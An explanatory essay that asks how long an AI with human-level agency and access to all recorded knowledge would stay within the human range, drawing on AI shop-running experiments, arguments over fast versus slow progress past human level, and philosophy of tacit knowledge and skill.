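# How long an AI with human agency and unlimited knowledge would stay comparable to people

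## What the question asks and how an answer can be measured

The question concerns a hypothetical AI that plans, persists, judges and learns from experience about as well as a typical adult, but can draw on everything people have ever recorded. Would it perform within the human range, from a beginner to the best person alive, and how long would it stay there? This is related to the question people often ask about when AI will reach "human level", meaning roughly that it can do most of what people can do, but here the AI is assumed to have human-level agency from the start.

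Suppose two managers open small shops on the same street on the same day with the same money. One is a typical adult with an ordinary education who has never worked in retail. The other is the imagined agent, which has no more patience, foresight or common sense than the first manager but can consult every retail textbook, tax code, wholesaler's catalogue and published study of shoppers. On the first morning, the agent probably has better stock and tidier accounts. Neither manager knows that the street gets busy at half past eight, or that one supplier's invoices are always wrong, because nobody has written these things down. Both have to discover them by running their shops, and by assumption they learn from experience about equally well.

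Something like half of this experiment is already running in San Francisco. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the start-up Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to Luna, an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude models, with instructions to run a shop and its two employees. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it, while one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) adds that Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for existing policies; a founder of the company thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. Luna also approved every request for time off, including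 some that forced the shop to close for lack of staff, and the shop had not made a profit after four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*.

Luna lacks agency, which here means the ability to set subgoals, act over many steps, notice and recover from errors, and learn from the results. The thought experiment adds human agency by assumption and leaves Luna's knowledge unchanged.

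Recorded knowledge means everything written, filmed, measured or coded that an agent could look up. It excludes unrecorded facts, which are often the ones that matter in a shop. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) build an economic model in which a good decision needs both general knowledge that a community shares and knowledge of the particular situation. Records cover much of the general knowledge, but they cover a particular situation only where it leaves a trace, such as the till's log of sales.

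Skill means performing a task reliably under real conditions, not just being able to state how to do it. An agent that can recite the manual for every boiler has recorded knowledge, but it may still lack the skill to free a seized valve without causing a flood. Some of what a good heating engineer knows is tacit, meaning that she can do it but cannot fully put it into words.

### What "unlimited knowledge" could mean

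On the weakest reading of "unlimited knowledge", the agent can look up anything on record, but it still has to suspect that there is something to look up. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an account of an AI agent that ran a small shop in the company's offices, gives an example. An employee asked the agent, Claudius, to agree to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and a second agent, which acted as its chief executive, saw nothing wrong and were ready to go ahead. Another employee then told them that a US law of 1958, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. Claudius could have found the Act with its web browser, but it had not checked.

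On a stronger reading, the agent holds the whole record in memory and connects related facts, so it recalls the Act as soon as somebody mentions onions and a fixed future price together. Current language models fall between the two readings. The Onion Futures Act was very likely in the training text of the model behind Claudius, and the model could probably have described the Act on request, but it did not recall it when the contract came up. The assumption of integrated memory therefore needs to be explicit in any argument that relies on it, since access alone would not have stopped the onion deal.

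Unlimited knowledge could also mean omniscience, which would include facts nobody has recorded, such as the most that each passer-by would pay for a candle tomorrow. The question has to exclude this interpretation. No amount of reading provides such knowledge, and an omniscient shopkeeper would never need to test a price, notice a mistake or learn from one. Agency, the only thing the thought experiment fixes at human level, would hardly matter, and the AI would not be comparable to people even at the start.

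Omniscience is useful as a ceiling. In *RetailBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven language models run a simulated supermarket for 180 days and compared them with a "privileged oracle policy", which usually means a reference strategy with access to information the models don't get. Few models survived the whole period, and even the best runs ended well behind the oracle in net worth and sales. The researchers attributed the gap partly to models gathering too little evidence and lacking a consistent long-term policy. A human grocer might trail the oracle too, so the gap shows how much room the task leaves for better decisions, but not whether the models perform within the human range.

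### Comparable to whom

Suppose the agent's shop makes $30,000 in its first year. Whether that is comparable to a person's result depends on which shop owners we compare it with. The figures in this example are invented.

| Who runs the neighbouring shop | First-year profit |
|---|---|
| A typical adult | $10,000 |
| The same adult with a search engine or an AI assistant | $25,000 |
| A domain expert (a manager with long retail experience) | $40,000 |
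| A team of manager, buyer and bookkeeper | $70,000 |
| A top performer (the best shopkeeper known) | $100,000 |

The agent's $30,000 is three times the typical adult's result and less than a third of the best adult's. The adult with an assistant is perhaps the most informative comparison, because she can also look things up. She has the same agency as the agent, so the $5,000 difference between them is roughly what the agent gains from knowing the record instead of having to consult it. But her results rise whenever the assistant improves, which makes her hard to use as a fixed standard. The team is a useful comparison because people have always divided work to get around the limits of one memory. An agent that outperforms every individual shopkeeper may still do worse than an ordinary firm.

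In published tests of AI shopkeepers, the choice of measure can greatly change the verdict. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine and $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models at the time, averaged a net worth of $2,218 over five runs. One person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours and finished with $844. The model looks well above human level on average, but its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. The person played only once, so comparing worst cases is not quite fair either.

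Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder successor that lasts a full simulated year, with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Andon Labs, which created both tests, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in it. According to Epoch AI's undated description, even top models earn only a small fraction of that. The two tests differ in length and scoring, so their dollar figures can't be compared directly. Their human baselines also differ greatly, since one is a novice's afternoon and the other is an estimate of an expert's year. *MerchantBench* (2026), which simulates a year of running an online shop, again uses novices, in this case three people with no experience of e-commerce. Whether any such group can represent human level is a separate dispute.

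### Two meanings of "for long"

The question "How long would it stay comparable?" can refer to a single agent or to a series of replacements, and the two answers may be very different. An agent that its makers leave unchanged could run a shop for ten years and get better with experience. Its makers could instead replace it every few months with a more capable system.

The time a machine takes to cross the range of human ability depends on whether we measure the training of one system or the history of a whole line of systems. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and passed the best human players within hours. In *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, an online forum discussion, one contributor instead counts from the first chess program that reached the level of a weak human player, decades earlier. Both figures are correct, and the contributor allows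 that AlphaZero's hours may be the better guide to how quickly a future, more general system would cross the human range.

In real shops, learning on the job and model upgrades happen at the same time. By July Luna had moved to a newer model, Claude Fable 5, and according to News Anyway it still logged an employee's 91-minute delay in opening the shop as "no issue". Its record over the summer therefore doesn't cleanly separate what the agent learned from what the new model contributed. Claudius's business improved markedly between the first and second phases of Project Vend, but in the meantime Anthropic had replaced the underlying model twice, added a customer database and better web access, and made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Some lessons from the first phase carried over, but through people who rewrote the instructions, which is not how a human shopkeeper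 learns.

A short test cannot separate the two because, as *AutoVend* (2026) points out, a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after they are made. Somebody would have to keep the model unchanged and watch it for months.

### The first day and the years after

The size of the agent's lead on the first day is separate from how fast that lead grows. In the invented example, the agent starts out earning $20,000 a year more than the typical adult. If both raise their earnings by $5,000 each year, then after ten years the agent earns $80,000 and the adult $60,000. The gap is still $20,000, but the agent has gone from earning three times as much as the adult to earning a third more. If the agent's earnings rise by $15,000 each year instead, it earns $180,000 after ten years, far more than the best shopkeeper in the table.

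Unlimited knowledge directly affects the starting lead. It affects the growth only if knowing more also helps the agent learn faster from practice or work out things that nobody has yet recorded. Much of the disagreement about the thought experiment is about whether knowing more has either of these effects.

The growth rate also gives a simple estimate of time at human level, the years between a machine's passing the typical person and its passing the best person at a task:

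W = (B − T) / g

Here B is the best person's level, T is the typical person's level and g is the machine's yearly gain. With the shop's figures and a gain of $15,000 a year, W is (100,000 − 10,000) / 15,000, or six years. An agent that starts at $30,000 is already above the typical level and would pass the best shopkeeper in about four years and eight months. The gain can describe one agent's improvement with experience or the improvement across successive models, as long as the calculation uses the same one throughout.

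The formula assumes a steady rate of gain, and small departures from that rate change the answer a great deal. If the gain starts at $15,000 and doubles every year, the six years shrink to under three. If it halves every year, the total gain never exceeds $30,000, so a machine that started level with the typical adult approaches the experienced manager's $40,000 but never passes it. The formula also assumes that the people do not improve, although the adult with the improving assistant does.

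It also assumes a single scale. Running a shop involves bookkeeping, buying, pricing and managing an employee who is often late, even if profit reduces the result to one number. A machine might surpass the best bookkeeper in its first week but take years to manage the employee as well as a typical adult would. Each part of the job then has its own W, and the shop as a whole has one only after somebody decides how much each part counts. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, an analysis of how widely human abilities vary, acknowledges that no general measure of performance is meaningful across all possible minds. A comment in *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* argues further that a single number is of some use among people, because their abilities tend to be correlated, but of little use for anything else.

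Even on one clean scale, the distance from T to B mixes general ability with training in the task being measured. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* points out that a champion may owe her place to either or both. The imagined agent starts with a typical adult's ability and none of the champion's training, so if the gap is mostly training, practice could close it without any change to the agent itself. If the gap is mostly ability, practice alone would not be enough, and only the agent's knowledge or a better successor could close the rest.

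There are three main views. The first is that the AI would stay near human level only briefly, because the gap between a typical person and the best one is small compared with what a machine with unlimited knowledge could gain in a short time. The second is that it would stay there longer, because skill requires practice as well as knowledge, and the AI could improve only as fast as it could practice. The third is that there is no single human level to stay at, because the AI would be far above people in some abilities and below them in others from the start.

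## The view that human level would be brief

The argument that an AI would stay at human level only briefly has four premises. First, all human brains share nearly the same design. Second, the range from the least to the most capable person is therefore narrow compared with the range of possible minds. Third, nothing about the human range would slow a machine's progress through it. Fourth, a machine that enters this range with more memory, speed and knowledge than any person is already near the top.

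### One brain design and a narrow band

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the first two premises in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. It first appeared in May 2008, according to the forum post *Seq Rerun My Childhood Role Model*. Yudkowsky writes that the everyday scale of intelligence runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein, because people deal socially only with other people. On the scale he prefers, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the low end, and the scale extends far above Einstein.

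His main reason is anatomical. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences between them. He therefore considers the distance between them "tiny, in the space of brain designs". He adds that a chimpanzee could not tell which of them was the genius.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this scale at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Yudkowsky answers that the right-hand side is for things like a planet-sized computer, an idea he met in science fiction at age twelve. He admits that arguing from fiction is a fallacy. His better argument, in the same essay, is that evolution shaped the human brain for hunting and arguing over food, so even Einstein's brain was poorly suited to physics. People need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit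 numbers without paper. If an important insight takes five minutes, a person who is awake for sixteen hours a day has time for 12 × 16 × 30 = 5,760 of them a month, and no scientist comes close. This figure ignores false starts and waiting for data, so it is a poor guide to what a machine could achieve, but it makes it hard to believe that Einstein was near the limit.

Scott Alexander writes in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* that, on Yudkowsky's view, an AI that reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030 might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level the next day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same comparison between minds in his book *Superintelligence*. According to a critical review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expects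 an AI to go far beyond human intelligence probably within a few years of matching it, and quite possibly within hours or minutes.

### Why progress might not slow down at the top

A narrow band could still take a long time to cross if each step were harder than the last. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, finds no obvious reason why the difficulty should begin at the human level. The width of the birth canal limits the size of the human brain, the brain's energy needs limit how many cells it can have, and neurons carry signals slowly. These limits have nothing to do with how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a coincidence if the gains ran out at the same level where these limits hold human brains. Sotala accepts that sharply diminishing returns probably begin somewhere, and that nobody knows whether the human level is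 close to that point.

He also looks for signs that extra ability stops helping among very able people. A fifty-year study in the United States followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people identified when they were young. About 1% of the general population earns a patent. The share was 3.8% in the bottom quarter of the study's top-1% group, 7.5% in the top quarter, and 19% among people selected at a rate of one in 10,000. These percentages do not measure how much abler one group was than another, since competition can turn a small lead in ability into a large difference in careers. But they keep rising, whereas they should level off if extra ability stopped helping near the top.

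Most of Sotala's case comes from research on human expertise. Drawing on the psychologists Gary Klein and Anders Ericsson, he describes experts as having built up mental representations, learned patterns that let them recognize what matters in a situation, what to expect next and what to do. One of Klein's cases is a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot for a small fire and too quiet for a large one. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed just after they left. The real fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. A novice has to reason such things out step by step, and often does it badly.

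People build these patterns through practice, but only when they find out how well they did. Sotala cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants among the professions that perform well, and clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers among those that perform badly. Forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, while an intelligence analyst may never find out. Daniel Kahneman and Klein add that the field must contain stable patterns, since practice doesn't help with events that nobody could predict.

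Sotala points out that feedback can also come from records, so this research does not necessarily favour a long stay at human level, even though practice takes time. Serious chess players spend more time studying published games than playing opponents. They guess a grandmaster's next move, look it up, and try to see what they missed. An AI could do this with every published game at once. It could also test its predictions of how people behave against the arguments, emails and videos people have put online.

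An agent that can draw on everything ever recorded can thus practise on a huge number of past cases and check its answers against what happened. This works only where somebody recorded both the situation and the outcome. A shop, for example, has no record of why customers left without buying. Sotala himself expects that physics would need new experiments.

Experts also run simulations in their heads, but Klein found that these usually involve only about three causes and six steps. Sotala thinks that a machine with a larger working memory could do far better, and he uses a forecasting tournament to suggest that modest improvements can make a large difference. The organisers scored forecasts on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. The best participants, called superforecasters, scored 0.25 after the first year, compared with 0.37 for everyone else, and 0.07 after the second.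 They predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away, although they had no special expertise in most of the questions and probably did not consider vastly more factors.

The superforecasters were people, however, so their results also show that people vary widely in forecasting ability. Sotala, whose conclusion is more modest than Bostrom's, writes that we cannot rule out a machine gaining significant abilities in a relatively short time.

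### Why this agent makes the case stronger

In most discussions, a machine reaches "human level" on average, with some abilities above the typical person's and others below. The imagined agent has no abilities below that level. If planning, persistence, judgement and learning were the last things people did better, a machine that matched people in them would be ahead in everything else. For example, it would have read every medical journal and would never forget a supplier's terms. Even its weakest abilities would be at human level, and any further progress would start from there.

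The gap between the agent and the best people depends on how knowledge and agency combine. In an invented example, a typical adult scores 50 out of 100 on each, a top performer scores 90 on each, and the agent scores 100 on knowledge and 50 on agency.

| If results depend on | Typical adult | Imagined agent | Top performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of the two | 100 | 150 | 180 |
| The product of the two | 2,500 | 5,000 | 8,100 |
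| The weaker of the two | 50 | 50 | 90 |

If performance is the sum of the scores, the agent starts well over halfway from the typical adult to the top performer. If it is their product, the agent starts a little under halfway. If performance depends only on the weaker ability, the agent's knowledge doesn't help. Luna, the AI shop manager in San Francisco, seems to fit this last case, since more retail knowledge would not have helped an agent that forgot its own attendance policy. A research question already answered in an obscure journal is closer to the case where the scores are added. The premise that the agent starts near the upper edge is therefore plausible for some tasks and false for others.

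The thought experiment also gives the agent only knowledge, so speed and a larger working memory are extra assumptions, though reasonable ones for software. Davis objects that speed merely saves time, since a slower machine can do everything a machine ten times as fast can, as long as somebody is willing to wait. This is a fair objection to the idea that speed alone produces a different kind of mind, but it has less force against the claim that human level would be brief, because that claim is about time. An agent that thinks ten times as fast gets ten years of thinking done in one, except where it has to wait for customers or deliveries.

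### How wide the human range is

The human range looks wider when measured by performance than by anatomy. AI Impacts cites a 1957 finding by the physicist William Shockley that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one round of the Putnam, a mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored 0 and at least one scored 100. Programmers may also differ tenfold, although this is disputed. These people were all good enough to enter their field, so the whole population probably varies more.

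Running shows a similar result and doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined. Runners' bodies have nearly the same design, yet the fastest people are about twice as fast as mediocre runners over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. A shared design evidently allows large differences in performance.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A Putnam score of zero means the problems were too hard for that entrant, but it doesn't measure how far below the winner she was. AI Impacts itself says it is unclear how common tenfold differences are, and how much they come from general ability rather than from learning or from skills that have little to do with thinking. The imagined agent could close any part of the gap that comes from learning by practicing.

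AI Impacts also compares the human range only with lower levels of intelligence, and leaves open how far intelligence could extend above it. Yudkowsky's claim is mostly about the levels above. Both could be right, since the distance from an average person to Einstein could be larger than the distance from a mouse to an average person and still be tiny compared with the range beyond Einstein. Nobody has measured that range. Bostrom expects the gap between a superintelligence and people to be like the gap between people and mice. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Elephants have much bigger brains than mice but have not built a civilisation.

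A wide human range doesn't guarantee that a machine would stay within it for long either. Suppose a machine starts level with the least productive researcher in Shockley's laboratories and has to increase its output tenfold to match the best. If its output grows each year by the amount it started with, it needs nine years. If its output doubles every year, it needs about three years and four months. But machines took decades to cross the human range in chess and Go, so steady doubling is not a safe assumption.

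### What similar brains say about the difficulty of improvement

Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, disputes the inference that AI will progress quickly through the human range because human brains are similar. She compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow car in the yard may just have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to mend because somebody has already designed a fast car. Someone building his own car therefore can't infer that once it reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be as fast as the best car in the yard. He still has to do the design work, which took about two centuries in the history of cars. The smartest people may likewise be better copies of the same design as everyone else, in which case their similarity to other people is no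 guide to how hard it is to design an improvement.

Grace adds a deliberately absurd example. A dead person's brain closely resembles a living person's, and AI passed the level of a dead person long ago, but nobody took this as a sign that it was about to pass living people.

Her explanation of why people differ in intelligence starts from harmful mutations. Each generation's genomes contain new copying errors, and a random change to a working brain is more likely to damage it than to improve it. Natural selection removes harmful mutations slowly, because people who carry a few of them still have children. The number of these mutations settles where selection removes as many in each generation as copying adds. Some people carry more of them than others by chance, and so people differ in intelligence.

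Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each child receives one new harmful mutation on average and that selection removes 2% of the existing ones in each generation. The average person then carries 50 of them, because 2% of 50 is one. If chance distributes them independently, about seven people in ten carry between 43 and 57. If each mutation lowers a test score by one point, scores will vary noticeably from person to person. The spread would be the same whether designing a better brain were easy or nearly impossible.

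The argument depends on harmful mutations causing much of the variation in intelligence, which Grace presents only as a possibility. She also says the range of human ability would be informative after all if the harm from a typical mutation reflected how hard it was to design a slightly cleverer person.

Even if the argument is correct, it does not show that progress through the human range would be slow. As AI Impacts points out, people would differ noticeably whatever the underlying facts about intelligence, so the differences are poor evidence about whether AI would cross that range in a day or over decades.

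### Replies to Grace

A commenter on Grace's post objected that dead brains differ from living ones in the most important respect, their electrical activity. Grace agreed, and said her point was that brains can look alike and still differ in ways that matter.

The same reader made a better objection. Computers might quickly become copies of a given design with fewer flaws, and one design might allow a wider range of intelligence than people span. With the invented numbers above, even the luckiest of eight billion people would carry about a dozen harmful mutations, so a brain of the same design with none would outscore everyone alive.

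Grace replied that the best AI at any moment is by definition the best anyone has managed to design. In a field that attracts so much effort, it would be strange to have a good design but only broken copies of it.

Which view is right about the imagined agent depends on how its makers gave it human agency. If they copied a typical adult's brain into software, faults included, finding and fixing those faults might soon take the agent far past the best human. If they reached the typical adult's level through years of engineering, that level is the best they can do so far. Improving the agent further requires more engineering, and the similarity between human brains does not make that work easier.

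Another reason Davis expects the last stretch to be hard is that researchers know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the thinking all people share, because there are so few Einsteins to study. He accepts that the difference between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with that between a man and a mouse. But if the makers had to understand genius to build it, the small final step could take longer than the large one before it. This objection is weaker than it was in 2014, because much of modern AI gets its abilities from training, without its makers understanding them first.

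Alexander finds both sides persuasive and tries to reconcile them. He doubts that mutations are the whole answer, because they leave the gap between a mouse and an average person as large as before. He also considers whether people are bad at chess because their brains evolved for other things. He compares this to a child whose powerful computer is locked so that it only runs Minecraft. She could build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it would be painfully slow. This might explain chess, but it does not explain driving, which uses the abilities the brain evolved for. In 2017 Alexander saw driving software stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

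His favorite explanation is that people are so far beyond other animals that even the differences among people are large. He imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If a project takes five years to reach the chimpanzee's 20 and continues at the same rate, it gains four points a year. It would then spend (200 − 100) / 4, or 25 years, at human level, from the average person to Einstein.

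He acknowledges that his evidence for such a scale is thin. The encephalization quotient, a measure of brain size relative to body size, is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if measured by subtraction (5 points against 2), but smaller if measured by division (a factor of three against a factor of five). Brain volume in a sample of 46 men ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That range is about as wide as the gap between the smallest of these brains and a chimpanzee's, but brain volume is only a weak guide to intelligence.

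Alexander also sees that his explanation could support a brief period at human level. If evolution made people so much more intelligent than chimpanzees in a short time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compares intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. In that case the rate would rise above four points a year, and the 25 years could shrink to almost nothing.

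These objections do not refute the premise that human brains share one design, or the modest claim that Einstein was probably not close to the limit of possible intelligence. But the narrow band holds only for brain designs. It does not show how far apart two people's performance is, or how much effort it would take to build a machine that matches the better one. The view that human level would be brief therefore has to rest on how fast the agent improves and how much its knowledge is worth in practice. Sotala gives reasons to expect fast improvement wherever records can supply the feedback, but elsewhere the agent has to practise, as people do.

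## The view that human level would last because knowledge is not skill

People who expect the agent to stay near human level for a long time argue that reading alone makes nobody skilled, and that recorded knowledge leaves out much of what skilled people know. If the agent has to practise as people do, it may start as little more than a well-informed beginner.

### Knowing that and knowing how

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all and still plays badly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, or may not see how it applies to the position on the board. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, had a similar problem with the onion contract.

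Ryle concludes that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. His opponents, whom he calls intellectualists, hold that people act intelligently only when they first consider some truth or rule and then apply it. Ryle answers that people can also consider rules well or badly, since they can pick the wrong rule or misread the right one. On his opponents' view, a chess player who wanted to consider the rules well would first have to consider a further rule about which rules to consider, and another before that, so he would never move a piece.

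Ryle makes the same point with a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's. A pupil understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher offers an extra premise, that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. More premises won't help him, because he lacks the ability to draw an inference. Ryle thinks people acquire such abilities through exercises, with examples to follow and criticism of their mistakes, and that written rules are mainly useful to beginners.

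The regress defeats the claim that every skilled act begins with consulting a rule, but it is a weaker objection to the idea that skill consists of knowledge people act on directly. A driver who knows that red means stop can brake without reciting the fact. Ryle considered a version of this idea, that a good player knows the maxims "implicitly", and objected that a fool could also know them implicitly and still play badly.

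Ryle's view was long standard among philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the opposing view, intellectualism, in 2001. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* quotes their claim that Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows that some particular way of riding is a way for her to ride, and she thinks of it "under a practical mode of presentation". A mode of presentation is the way a person thinks of something. Hannah might think of the same movements as a diagram in a book or as something she can do, and only the second, practical way counts as knowing how. Pavese, in *Skill in Epistemology II*, defines intellectualism more simply as the view that knowing how to do a task means knowing a true answer to the question of how one could do it oneself.

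In *Practical modes of presentation*, Glick (2015) objects that a person could know that something is a way to swim without knowing how to swim, and argues that practical modes of presentation do not solve this problem.

On either account, the imagined agent probably has to practise, and the philosophers disagree mostly about what to call the thing that practice adds. On Ryle's account, the agent has a typical adult's judgement, so unlike the stupid chess player, it already knows how to follow advice about as well as most people. But it has none of a surgeon's or a grandmaster's know-how until it has practised. On Stanley and Williamson's account, the agent knows every recorded fact about how to ride a bicycle, but a book does not seem able to supply the practical mode of presentation. If it could, the agent would know from the start how to do everything people have ever properly described.

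Neither account shows how long this takes. Piñeros Glasscock argues that know-how comes in degrees and that people gain it gradually by practising. He thinks neither account explains this properly.

### What skilled people cannot put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explains why the record leaves so much out. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even believe a wrong explanation. She pays attention to the road and relies on many small movements without attending to them. Polanyi calls her knowledge of the road focal and her knowledge of the movements subsidiary. People can describe what they attend to, but often not what they rely on. They perform worse if they switch their attention to what they rely on, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball.

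Recognition works in much the same way. British police used a file of 550 facial features to build a likeness from a witness's memory, but the result was still only one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognized him only in a film of him walking. In an experiment Polanyi cites, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon began to expect the shocks at the right moments, but named the wrong syllables when asked which ones they were reacting to.

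Polanyi accepts that research can make some of this explicit. Motion studies identify movements that athletes or workers were unaware of, and the imagined agent would have read all of these studies. But a learner who has mastered each movement separately must still discover how to coordinate them. Similarly, a medical student who has learned a disease's symptoms from a textbook can't use this knowledge until she has practised at the bedside. A teacher's instructions always leave something that the pupil has to work out for herself.

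### The laser nobody could build from papers

The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied trained physicists who had to close the gap between knowledge and skill. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. The laser needs an even electric discharge, but at such pressures the current tends to jump through the gas as an arc. The Canadians solved this problem by using very short pulses. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members and later visited five laboratories in North America.

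Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser.

One reason is that the builders did not know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that a physicist working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long. The wire's inductance, which opposes rapid changes in current, was then too high for the laser to work. Physicists who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

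Information could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow these instructions found the electrodes impossible to make. Two others built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly into shape and the other, in America, with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

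Some of the missing information was secret rather than tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always proves you have done something but never enables anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Collins acknowledges that a new experimental field suits his argument unusually well, and that somebody might still build the laser from publications. He mentions a later article with scale drawings and part numbers, but the American laboratory that set out to follow it first phoned its authors to check the measurements.

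The imagined agent could avoid the mistake with the capacitor because Collins has since described it in print. The agent might have avoided it even in 1970, since textbooks already explained inductance. But every new device has details like this, and somebody has to find out which of them matter. The laser case is therefore good evidence that the agent would need practice and contact with other people when working at the edge of experimental science. It is weaker evidence about old trades, where people have had much longer to write down what goes wrong.

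### Machines that learn what nobody wrote down

Machines can acquire tacit knowledge. Neural networks now routinely recognize faces, one of Polanyi's main examples of it. Developers train them on large numbers of labelled photographs without specifying which features to look for.

In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls a chess program that he and two other students wrote in 2001. It judged positions by counting nine points for a queen, five for a rook and so on. A reader's comment on the essay points out that people had worked out these values over thousands of games, whereas AlphaZero started without them and learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero's skill consists of numbers in a network, which nobody can simply read off as a list of maxims. This fits Ryle's account well, since AlphaZero learned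 how to play without first learning any truths about good play.

Besides descriptions, the record includes films of surgeons at work and recordings of millions of conversations. A network trained on them can pick up patterns that the surgeons and speakers could not have stated. How much this helps the agent depends on how it learns, which the thought experiment does not specify. If it consults the record and learns as a typical adult would, it could watch every film of a cyclist ever made and still be unable to ride a bicycle. If its makers trained it on the record, as developers train language models, it might have many unwritten skills on the first day.

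Even then, a film doesn't show how hard the surgeon presses. AlphaZero also had the exact rules of its game and learned each result as soon as the game ended, unlike the physicists with their lasers.

In a 2010 book that Taber reviews, Collins argues that some tacit knowledge belongs to society as a whole, and that it lets people, but not machines, act in ways that depend on social context. The claim about machines now looks too strong for written conversation, because language models have learned from examples to write differently to a bank manager than to a friend. It is easier to defend for managing staff, judging by Luna's handling of the employee who was late.

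### Knowledge that is local or private

Lee thinks chess has misled people about AI. Chess players can see the whole board and the rules never change, so a program can always improve with more computing power or better algorithms. But translating a document, inventing something or running an organization depends at least as much on knowledge.

Lee compares an AI to a physics student who learns quickly while she is reading about the discoveries of Newton and Einstein, and much more slowly once she has to make her own. If 20 textbooks take her to the frontier of physics, reading 200 will not make her superhuman, because the other 180 mostly repeat what she already knows. Writing in late 2023, he therefore suspected that AI would level off around human performance on many tasks once it reached the frontier of human knowledge.

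This comparison is less convincing for the imagined agent, which would be at the frontier of physics, medicine and tax law at once. No person is, so an agent that levelled off there could still be well ahead of any individual. Lee would reply that knowledge of one subject is often useless in another, as French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket, to use his example. Written knowledge also isn't the limit in every subject, since developers now train language models by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems whose answers software can check.

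Lee expects progress beyond the frontier to be slow because it requires real-world trial and error. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. Suppose each test took a day and an agent with all recorded knowledge could rule out 90% of the materials beforehand (both figures are invented). It would still need 160 days of testing, instead of 1,600. Bostrom told Lee that a more intelligent designer could avoid much of this trial and error by choosing designs that work even if some measurements are slightly off, like Lego bricks that click into place. That is plausible for some inventions, but someone has to know which designs tolerate such errors.

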